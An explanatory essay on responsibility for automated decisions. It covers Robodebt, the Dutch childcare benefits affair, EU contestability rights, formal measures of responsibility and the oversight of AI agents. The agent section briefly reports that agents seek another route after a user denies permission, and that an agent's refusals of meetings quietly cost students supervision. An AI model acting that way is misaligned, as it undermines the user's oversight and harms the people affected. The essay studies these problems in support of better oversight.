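Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. She also found that Alan Tudge, who became minister for human services in 2016, abused his power by using benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme.

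The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) had the narrower task of deciding whether six people had engaged in corrupt conduct. In March it found that two had: Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison (Information Age, *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*). *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* (SBS News) reports that the NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

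The two inquiries weigh Morrison's ignorance differently, but their conclusions are compatible. A minister who doesn't ask an obvious question can fail in his duty without being corrupt. If Morrison had good reason to ask, his ignorance is a poor excuse for the harm to claimants, whatever his officials did.

In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement, under which the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more. It covers a new claim that officials acted unlawfully and either knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether that claim is true of any official. Justice Beach thought proving it against individuals carried risks, but holding the government liable for its officials' acts would have been easy. The claimants could therefore get compensation without first working out what each official had known.

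The settlement also covers people other than those who received a demand. Someone close to a person who died can claim if the false debt materially contributed to the death and the claimant developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt caught many people who had made no mistake, while the Dutch tax office wrongly accused parents of fraud over minor errors. Parents who claimed childcare benefit had to send in supporting documents, for example, and officials assumed fraud when these were late (DutchNews, 2023). Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office stopped these parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number of wrongly accused parents in the tens of thousands and notes that the authorities considered dual nationality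 a risk factor.

One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, which was more than the mother earned. Fines for late payment raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). That figure does not show how many of these children would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

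Providing documents was a reasonable duty for parents, and most of them presumably had the means to do it. The injustice was in how they were penalized when they failed. The principle about means is therefore not enough, and the penalty for breaking a limited duty must also be in proportion to the breach. For example, a patient who forgets to mention a headache should not lose her place in the queue.

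The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Three years later, a parliamentary committee of inquiry presented the Tweede Kamer's report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), which traces much of the misery to wrong choices in making and carrying out laws. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the committee spread responsibility across the whole state, concluding that cabinet and parliament had failed residents, bodies such as the tax authority had acted unlawfully and the judiciary had offered no protection.

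Such a finding may be accurate and still leave a parent wondering who will answer her. She can't learn from a cabinet's resignation why an official decided that she was a fraudster.

### Being able to contest a decision

*Contestability* is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Methnani and colleagues argue that explaining how a system reached a decision does not give people this ability. To defend a contested decision, an organisation has to show that the decision was correct and permissible. This requires examining the choices of the people around the system as well as the system itself.

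Robodebt illustrates the difference. Its mistake was to use averages as proof of a debt. The woman who earned A$26,000 could have received a complete explanation and found no error in the arithmetic or the tax record. To challenge the use of averages, she would have needed to know the law or find someone who did.

People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won numerous rulings against income averaging. The scheme continued anyway, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. A successful challenge could therefore end one person's debt while the department sent the same demand to others. In the Netherlands, according to the committee, parents could not rely on the courts at all.

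According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Royal Commission recommended that agencies that automate decisions offer a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that the benefits agency have a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention and, unless the law expressly says otherwise, stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. Pausing collection matters a great deal to people with little money, who may otherwise have to pay before anyone hears their case.

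The Australian government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. But in November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned that the country risked repeating Robodebt, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. Its main example was a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs. Older people can explain those needs to a human assessor, but the assessor has no authority to correct the tool's errors. In September, member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and guarantee a review. The House of Representatives was still considering it in November.

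### Rights in European law

European law already provides some of these rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give her view and demand that a human intervene.

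Because of the word "solely", a hospital might be tempted to have a nurse click "confirmed" and then argue that a human had decided. The empty check would then fail to protect the patient and also take away one of her rights. European data protection authorities advise that token human involvement does not count.

The EU Court of Justice closed a related loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting whether the applicant would repay. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to. The judgment concerned two separate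 organisations, so it is less clear how it applies to a hospital that runs the tool itself.

In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case of February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. In 2019 Coeckelbergh described the GDPR as granting only a right to information, so the Court has since moved the law towards what he wanted.

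The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. This could help someone who wants to correct an error in her credit file. In the triage case, it would be the kind of explanation that Lima and colleagues fear can shift blame to the patient.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including emergency triage systems, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, even if the decision is not fully automated. A person who believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the hospital case, the nurse's confirmation would not remove this right. But the article gives the right to the person subject to the decision and does not mention the relatives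 of someone who has died. It also provides only an explanation, not a right to have the decision changed.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that affect both articles. It wanted to let companies use Article 22's contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. It also proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems past the original date of August 2026. Article 86 depends on the classification of systems as high-risk.

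All these rights are most useful after the decision. A patient whose chest pain is getting worse cannot wait for a written explanation. She needs someone at the desk who will look at her again within minutes and has the authority to change the rating.

### How many people use such rights

Good figures on how often people contest automated decisions and win are scarce, and low numbers are hard to interpret. The Australian government recovered money from nearly nine in ten of the people it raised unlawful debts against. It could take the money from their benefits and tax refunds, so the recoveries don't show that those people accepted the debts.

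Redress procedures can miss many of the people they are meant to help. About 116,000 people had registered for the second Robodebt settlement when Justice Beach approved it, but the unlawful debts had affected about 433,000. One objector argued that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it. In the Netherlands, 722 affected families had asked for help after losing their children. By early 2024, 30 of them had obtained extended visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children were back home.

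Some people may have decided that a small payment was not worth claiming. Others may have been ill, ashamed or unaware of the offer, and a right that depends on filling in a form helps them least. An organisation that already holds the records should therefore correct its errors without waiting for each person to complain. If the relatives discover that the triage tool rated patients by the number of symptoms in their notes, the hospital should search its records for other patients the tool rated low for the same reason and call them back.

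## Calculating each party's share

A hospital can repair its triage tool without settling how much of a patient's death was due to the company, the board or the nurse. Under the legal test of causation, all three count as causes and are not ranked, and juries that divide fault into percentages rely on judgement. Several researchers have tried to calculate such shares, but their formulas measure different things and can give the same nurse a share anywhere from 0 to 1.

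### How near an act came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If Mr B wins by 6 votes to 5, each of his voters made the difference. If he wins by 11 to 0, he would have won without any one of them, so each seems less responsible for the result. The two computer scientists define a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's act to make the difference. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

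1. List the relevant acts and events, and write down how the outcome depends on them.
2. Change the act in question and leave everything else as it was. If the outcome disappears, k is 0 and the degree is 1.
3. If the outcome remains, find the fewest other changes after which it would still happen with the act but not without it. That number is k.
4. If no such changes exist, the act was not a cause and its degree is 0.

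In the 11 to 0 election, one voter switching sides would not change the result. If five of the others had voted for Mr G, the count would have been 6 to 5 and her vote would have decided it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

In the triage case, the harm required both a wrong rating and the nurse's confirmation. Either a correct rating or a refusal by the nurse would have prevented it without any other change, so the rating and the confirmation each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

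Now suppose a nurse wrongly sends a patient to the back of the queue on a night when a manager has left the ward without a doctor. Either failure alone would have delayed treatment long enough to kill the patient. Putting the patient first would have helped only if a doctor had also been on the ward. That is one other change, so k is 1 and the nurse's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The manager's is also 1/2.

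These degrees need not add up to one. They total 11/6 in the election, 2 for the rating and the confirmation, and 1 for the nurse and the manager. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure can help designers, because a component with a degree of 1 for keeping a system working has no backup. It is less suitable for judging people after an accident, because a second fatal failure halves the degree of the first. Each lapse at a badly run hospital could therefore have a lower degree than the only lapse at another hospital.

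The result also depends on which alternatives an investigator considers realistic. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's has a degree of 1 if the investigator can consider a case where Billy throws and misses. If Billy never misses, that case is unrealistic and her degree falls to 1/2.

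The basic formula also doesn't account for how much each person did. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load would have broken it. The formula gives each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern propose weighting the acts, which would give 0.9 and 0.1. (In their own version, the porch can bear 999 pounds. Both loads were then necessary, so their definition gives each person 1, not the 1/2 they state.) Using this method for a board's decision or a nurse's click would require someone to invent a weight, since these acts can't be measured in pounds.

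### Dividing a fixed total

A voter on the winning side of a 100 to 99 vote has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does the only voter in a 1 to 0 victory. The first voter might object that 99 other people voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern mention work on a definition that would separate such cases using the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group produces among its members.

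If the parties joined one at a time, each party's share would be the proportion of all possible orders in which its arrival brings about the outcome. With a wrong rating and a confirmation, there are two orders. Whichever comes second completes the harm, so each gets 1/2.

The nurse and the manager on the night without a doctor also get 1/2 each, because whichever failure comes first is enough. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's measure, the Shapley value therefore does not distinguish two failures that were both necessary from two that were each sufficient.

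| Case | Degree of responsibility | Sum of degrees | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election won 11 to 0 | 1/6 each | 11/6 | 1/11 each |
| Election won 6 to 5 | 1 for each winning voter | 6 | 1/6 for each winning voter |
| Wrong rating and confirmation, both necessary | 1 each | 2 | 1/2 each |
| Two failures, either of them sufficient | 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 each |

The Shapley values divide a fixed total of one, so each share depends on how many parties the investigator lists. Suppose the company built its tool on another firm's model, and the harm would not have happened without a flaw in that model. Listing the supplier as a separate party cuts the nurse's share from 1/2 to 1/3, although she did the same thing. Her degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure stays at 1.

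### Adding what people knew

Each number is the same whether the nurse had the patient's notes or saw only a coloured label. Chockler and Halpern account for this difference with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person could expect her act to have, given what she believed before acting.

One example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

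Suppose the nurse with the label knows that one in 200 patients rated low has a fatal emergency. Her degree of blame for confirming the rating is 1/200. If the notes mention chest pain, and a nurse who read them would put the danger at one in five, the nurse with the notes has a degree of blame of 1/5. This assumes the investigator judges her by what she should have known. If she never opened the notes, judging her by what she actually believed would give 1/200 again. Chockler and Halpern leave this choice to the law, and note that different legal theories have used what a person knew, what she should have known, and what she knew afterwards.

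Even the degree of blame leaves out much of what makes someone blameworthy. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions ignore intentions and the alternatives a person had. A nurse who knowingly takes a one-in-five risk because another patient has stopped breathing would get the same degree of blame as one who takes it to finish early. A nurse whose degree of blame is 1/200 may deserve no blame at all if the risk was reasonable.

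Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility matches some ordinary judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which members of a group had to count triangles. The measure predicted participants' assignments of responsibility better than either a simple test of whether the result depended on each member or a model based on how far each member's count was from the right one. It therefore describes well how people judge groups, though those judgements can be unfair.

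### The operator's share of many decisions

Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to a single event whose details are known. The engineers Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted a number that designers could estimate in advance, averaged over many decisions. Their model asks how uncertain the final action remains once one knows everything that the automation measured, concluded and recommended. They attribute whatever uncertainty is left to the human:

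Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The bar means "given". H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible results, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0.

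If the tool only classifies patients and the nurse makes the final decision, the formula simplifies to H(X | Y) / H(X), where Y is the tool's rating and X is the nurse's decision. Suppose the tool rates 50 of 100 patients as urgent and 50 as low priority, and the nurse reverses five ratings in each group. She also rates 50 patients as urgent and 50 as low priority, so H(X) is 1 bit. Whichever rating the tool gives, there is a 90% chance that she agrees with it. The remaining uncertainty, H(X | Y), is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her share of the responsibility is about 47%.

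A nurse who reverses one rating in ten therefore has nearly half of the responsibility on this measure. Her share would be about 8% if she reversed one in a hundred, 0% if she confirmed every rating, and 100% if her decisions had no connection with the ratings.

The formula does not measure whether she was right to disagree. A nurse who reversed ten ratings by tossing coins would also score 47%, while one who read every file carefully and almost always reached the same conclusion as an excellent tool would score close to 0.

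Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies targets and lets a human decide whether to attack. They assumed that the human combines the weapon's classification with her own information perfectly. If she and the weapon give the same weight to each kind of mistake, her share depends mainly on their relative ability to tell targets from other objects. Her share is below 20% when the weapon is more than twice as good at this as she is, and close to 0 when it is more than three times as good.

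Her share rises again if she and the machine's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. In one calculation, where the machine was three times as good as the human, her share was below 10% when their thresholds for attacking were similar, and between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten. A hospital might see something similar if a company set its tool to avoid long queues while the nurses cared more about missed emergencies, because the nurses would have good reason to overrule even a very accurate tool.

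The model gives the same share to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, because both compare the machine's output with their own information and then decide. The only difference is whether they have to act in order to agree. But the model ignores time, which matters a great deal to someone who has to notice an error before it takes effect. It also assumes that people and machines behave consistently, so it is a poor fit for a nurse who tires over a long shift. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* applied the model to a real operator's job, but only as a proof of concept, and notes that many roles have too few people for a systematic survey.

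### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective while a red or green square showed a classification system's result. Each student judged 100 items with each of two systems.

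In the first experiment, with 60 students, the researchers made the rectangles easy to tell apart for some students and hard for others, so that some had high ability and others low. The more accurate system classified 87% of items correctly and the less accurate one 69%. In the second experiment, 30 students of low ability used two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One gave each kind of mistake the same weight as the students did, while the other raised many false alarms to miss almost no defects.

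The researchers calculated the model's prediction and the share that the students' choices implied. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student's ability | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
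| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, theoretical shares correlated with measured shares at 0.98, and measured shares with felt shares at 0.94. So the model predicts well where people will contribute more and where less, but it is much worse at predicting how much they contribute when a weak human works with a strong system. In that case it predicted a human share of 12%, but the students' share was 46% in one experiment and 43% in the other.

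Those students overestimated their own ability and relied on the system too little. They would have done better to follow the coloured square every time. Researchers have found the opposite error, automation bias, in physicians, and both errors make decisions worse. A hospital should therefore not try to raise a nurse's share for its own sake.

The table's ratings of felt responsibility come from questions about contribution, such as whether the student had relied more on the system than on her own ability. Students were also asked whether a human who used the system remained responsible for the process. Those of low ability who had used the accurate system gave an average answer of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer adjusted the scales before comparing the answers and found similar patterns. The unadjusted answers may mean that people can think they contributed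 little to a decision and still hold the human responsible for it, but this evidence is not conclusive because the two questions were worded differently.

### One decision that went wrong

An average over thousands of ratings is little help in judging responsibility for a single event, such as a patient's death. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) admit that nobody can calculate the ResQu share for a single event, because the formula needs probabilities that can't be worked out from one event. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned, and Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning that turns out to be right.

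They propose two measures for such cases. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. The other estimates how reasonable the decision was, given all the information she had.

In one example, a system reports a signal, such as a fault, that occurs in 20% of cases. The report alone would put the probability of a fault at 72%, while the operator's own observation alone would put it at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. Because 8% is much closer to the operator's estimate than to the system's, the formula attributes 79% of the information to her. She ignores the report, but there is a fault.

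Given how bad Douer and Meyer assume each mistake to be, ignoring the report was clearly the better choice, so it gets the highest possible reasonableness score, 1. The operator did nothing wrong, even though they supplied most of the information behind a harmful decision.

These measures can also distinguish between the two triage nurses. The nurse with the label had no information of her own, so she contributed nothing. The nurse with the notes gets a share even if she ignored them, because the formula is based on the assumption that people use the information they have. If the notes and the rating together made an emergency likely enough to act on, her confirming the rating would also get a low score for reasonableness.

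The score for reasonableness is less precise than it looks. The better option scores 1, and the other option's score shrinks exponentially as the difference between their expected values grows. In the example, believing the report scores practically 0, but it would score about 0.2 if all the costs and benefits were divided by ten, even though the choice would be the same. An investigator can rely on which option scored 1 but should not read much into the other score.

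### A theorem about shares that cannot add up

These methods assume that one can describe each party's part separately. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that this becomes impossible in some groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. They represent such a group as a network, with arrows showing whose output affects whom, and set four conditions (*axioms*) for dividing responsibility among its members:

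- **Attributability:** only members whose actions affected the outcome may have a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share may exceed the probability with which that member could have predicted the outcome, given what it did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member must have a share above some minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into a hundred shares of 1%.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

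The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem applies only if the network contains a feedback loop with at least one human and one AI agent. For example, a diagnostic model's output might go to a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose notes go back to the diagnostic model. A triage tool that sends ratings to a nurse but does not use the nurse's replies forms no such loop.

The theorem also depends on how independent the AI agents are. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that an agent does something outside what its human supervisor would approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Both run from 0 to 1, and Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply them. Λ is the lowest product for any AI agent in such a loop. |C_min| is the number of members, human and artificial, in the smallest loop. The theorem says that no division can satisfy all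 four axioms if

Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

The proof's first step is that each member of the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability of at most 1 − Λ. The Foreseeability Bound limits each member's share to that value, and Attributability rules out any share in those outcomes for people outside the loop. The shares therefore add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Above the threshold, this bound is less than 1, which contradicts Completeness.

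One invented example is a clinical loop of two models and a physician. The diagnostic model has an executive autonomy of 0.30 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85, and their product is 0.255. The treatment model has 0.25 and 0.70, with a product of 0.175. Λ is the lower product, 0.175, which is far below the threshold for a loop of three, 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The three shares could add up to as much as 3 × (1 − 0.175), or 2.475, and they only need to add up to 1.

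In another example, a trading firm's smallest loop also has three members, and its Λ of 0.621 is just below the threshold. If its agents become more independent and Λ rises to 0.700, each member can have a share of at most 0.3. Three such shares total 0.9, so nobody can bear the remaining 10%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that *single-locus accountability* is impossible above the threshold. Single-locus accountability means any scheme that assigns each share to a particular individual based on what that individual did and could foresee. Audits and oversight boards help only if they also make the agents less independent. A firm could reduce the agents' autonomy, break the loop, or stop requiring that the shares add up to 1. If only half of the responsibility had to be assigned, the threshold for a loop of three would rise to about 0.833, and the trading firm would be below it again.

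The theorem also allows a group to hold some responsibility jointly rather than dividing all of it among its members. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions, but leave the method for later work. They also point to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. The trading firm's clients could then recover their full loss even though the individual shares add up to only 90%.

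### Where the theorem is weak

The Foreseeability Bound is much stricter than ordinary ideas about responsibility. Suppose the driver with epilepsy who hit a cyclist had only a 1% chance of injuring anyone on that trip. The axiom would limit her share of responsibility to 1% and leave nobody to bear the other 99%, even though the case involves neither AI nor a loop. A theorem that starts from this axiom is therefore of little use for judging negligence or recklessness, where the harm is often improbable beforehand.

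For the same reason, being below the threshold does not guarantee a fair division. The hospital's figure of 2.475 is a ceiling on what its three members could foresee. If each could foresee a death with a probability of only 0.1, their shares would add up to 0.3. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a division always exists below the threshold, but they have to assume that the members' powers of prediction add up to at least 1.

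The limit on prediction is also doubtful. If a network loses money on nine days out of ten, anyone who knows this can predict a loss with a probability of 0.9, however independent the AI agents are. The proof limits how much a member can learn about the outcome, but predicting something that usually happens doesn't require learning much. The tests on 3,000 randomly generated networks don't settle these questions, because they show only that the program follows the formulas.

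The model also takes the network as given. A board that decided to connect two AI models to a physician and the company that designed those models are both outside the loop, so they may have no share in the outcomes the theorem covers, even though they could have chosen a safer arrangement. An investigator who included their decisions might find them responsible for much of the missing 10%.

### What the numbers can show

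Completeness assumes a fixed total of responsibility, so a larger share for one person leaves less for the others. Many philosophers reject this assumption. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that nobody becomes less responsible merely because someone else is responsible too. If two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim, neither can claim to be only half responsible for the murder. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of them 1/2. It doesn't divide a fixed total, but it can still lower one person's score because of what another person did.

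Philosophers who agree that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided still disagree about how responsible each person is. When two assassins shoot a man and it takes both bullets to kill him, Zimmerman thinks each is as responsible as if he had killed alone. Others think each is less responsible, because he only helped to cause the death. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each assassin a score of 1, in line with Zimmerman. No calculation can settle this dispute, because choosing a formula already means taking a side.

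Unlike blame, compensation can sensibly be calculated by dividing a fixed total, because the payments should add up to the sum the relatives lost. But a hospital that pays half of the compensation does not thereby admit to half of the blame.

A low ResQu share is most useful as a warning about the operator's job. Douer and Meyer describe a mismatch between the duties an organisation gives someone and her actual influence on the outcome. If a hospital makes a nurse responsible for catching errors and then finds that her share is 2%, it has probably created such a mismatch, and she may become a moral crumple zone.

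A share near 0 is not enough reason to excuse a nurse. A nurse would have a share of 0 if she was never given the notes, but also if she had the notes and time to read them and confirmed every rating without doing so. A share near 0 could also mean that the tool is so accurate that even a careful nurse rarely has reason to disagree. To help tell these cases apart, the hospital can run a trial with planted errors in which some nurses see the notes and others see only the rating. If the nurses with the notes catch many more of the errors, the fault lies in what the hospital shows the others.

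## Responsibility for AI agents whose steps nobody approves

A hospital can test its nurses with planted errors because a triage tool gives one rating per patient and waits for someone to confirm it. An *AI agent* takes a goal from its user, divides it into steps, and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account, seldom waiting for approval.

Such agents are already consumer products. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI began offering its agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026. Dots can send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Meta sells a rival called Muse.

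### Why approving each step fails

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux describe a research leader whose agent handles her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down minor requests, processing dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 an hour and she takes a minute to check each, she spends 40 minutes of every hour checking and gains little by delegating. If she reviews only weekly totals, any harm will have happened before she looks.

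A person who carefully checked every item could still miss the harm. Each time the agent turns down a student's meeting request, it has a decent reason, such as a full slot. But because students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked, students lose much of their supervision over the week. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

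Many people stop checking what their agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents that work with files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty involved automatic approval, which some users switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

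Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a more mixed picture. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those steps may have been fine, so the figure does not prove carelessness. New users auto-approve every step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that oversight changes form as users gain experience, rather than disappearing.

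Interrupting an agent works when something looks wrong at the time, but the students' lost meetings would not have looked wrong. Refusing a step also has limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission. A user who objected to the agent's goal then has to notice the new route and object again.

### Setting the terms beforehand

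Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which a person sets the terms before the agent acts. They compare it to the management writer Peter Drucker's advice that managers delegate by setting goals and limits, leaving the subordinate to work, and assessing the results. A human subordinate also learns a great deal from training and colleagues, and the manager can ask whether she understands why something matters. A person overseeing an agent can't count on either, so they have to write down what matters.

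Baum and colleagues call the result a *normative agenda*, and it has four kinds of content. In the research leader's agenda, the *purposes* might include answering every message within two days, and the *authorisation boundaries* might forbid the agent to send unpublished manuscripts outside the group. The *considerations* guide the agent where no rule settles the case, and would include her commitment to her students. The *escalation triggers* set when the agent must stop and ask her, for instance after it has turned down the same person twice.

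She then lets the agent work, inspects what it did, revises the agenda and repeats the cycle. She may realize only when she sees the week's refusals that she expected students to come before journalists, because she had never needed to say so. Inspection also gives other people a chance to object. A student, for example, might disagree with her order of priority. She can still intervene while the agent is working, but mainly in response to a trigger.

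A hospital could do the same if it replaced its triage tool with an agent that reorders the queue, requests blood tests and sends messages to waiting patients. The medical director might forbid the agent from moving anyone with chest pain down the queue and require it to call a nurse when a patient's pulse changes. Each week she would check whether any groups of patients had waited too long. Baum and colleagues see this as a way to meet the tracking condition for meaningful human control, because the agent responds to her long-term commitments as well as to the details of each case.

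### From a role to a duty to answer

Baum and colleagues think this kind of oversight already settles what the person is responsible for. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have duties, because of their roles, to guard against certain harms to others. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuries during operations.
2. The agenda sets out what the person's roles require her to protect, such as her students' supervision and her colleagues' unpublished work.
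3. When she hands an activity to an agent, guarding against these harms consists in setting the agenda, inspecting the results and revising it.
4. Therefore, by overseeing the agent in this way, she carries out her duty.
5. What she must answer for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand.
6. Therefore, when the agent causes such a harm, she must answer for whether the agenda and her inspections were adequate, even if she could neither foresee nor control the particular act.

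The fifth premise, which comes from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, lets Baum and colleagues avoid Matthias's problem because they don't look for someone who controlled the particular error. People delegate to give up that control, so nobody would be responsible if responsibility required it.

The third premise is the hardest to accept. Suppose the research leader hears by chance that her agent has just sent a manuscript to the wrong person. She should ask the recipient at once to delete it, and rewriting the agenda for next week would not be enough. Baum and colleagues could count her request as part of oversight, as they already do with the decision whether to deploy an agent. But the more they count as oversight, the closer the premise comes to being true by definition. They need only the weaker claim that setting and maintaining the agenda is a large part of her duty, because she must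 then still answer for how well she did it.

### Answering without being at fault

They also hold that she must answer even if the agenda was adequate and she inspected the results carefully. Kiener developed this idea in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) to solve a puzzle about a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would find the driver callous if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him.

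According to Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. Answering means giving one's reasons for acting as one did, not just reporting what happened, as a witness would. Answerability is *strict* because it does not require fault. If a driver kills a child in an accident through no fault of his own, the parents can still demand an answer from him, because he contributed to the death and, like every driver, had a duty to guard against accidents. It may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

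A good justification or excuse still rules out blame, so the driver who took every care is not to blame. The research leader might justify the refusals by showing that the other meetings were more urgent, or she might admit that the agenda was wrong but explain that she could not reasonably have noticed the gap. Her students are entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct which factors the agent considered.

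Legal strict liability can oblige someone to pay or expose her to punishment however careful she was. In Kiener's account, evidence that she took care is a good answer and protects her from blame. Capes (2019) argues in *Strict Moral Liability* that strict liability exists in morality as well. If so, the driver might owe the family more than an answer, but Kiener's view does not depend on Capes's claim.

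The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had a chance in the situation to respond to the reasons against what they did. A driver who could not have seen the child had no such chance. Kiener replies that the driver had one earlier, when he could check his brakes and choose his speed. The research leader has a similar chance each time she revises the agenda.

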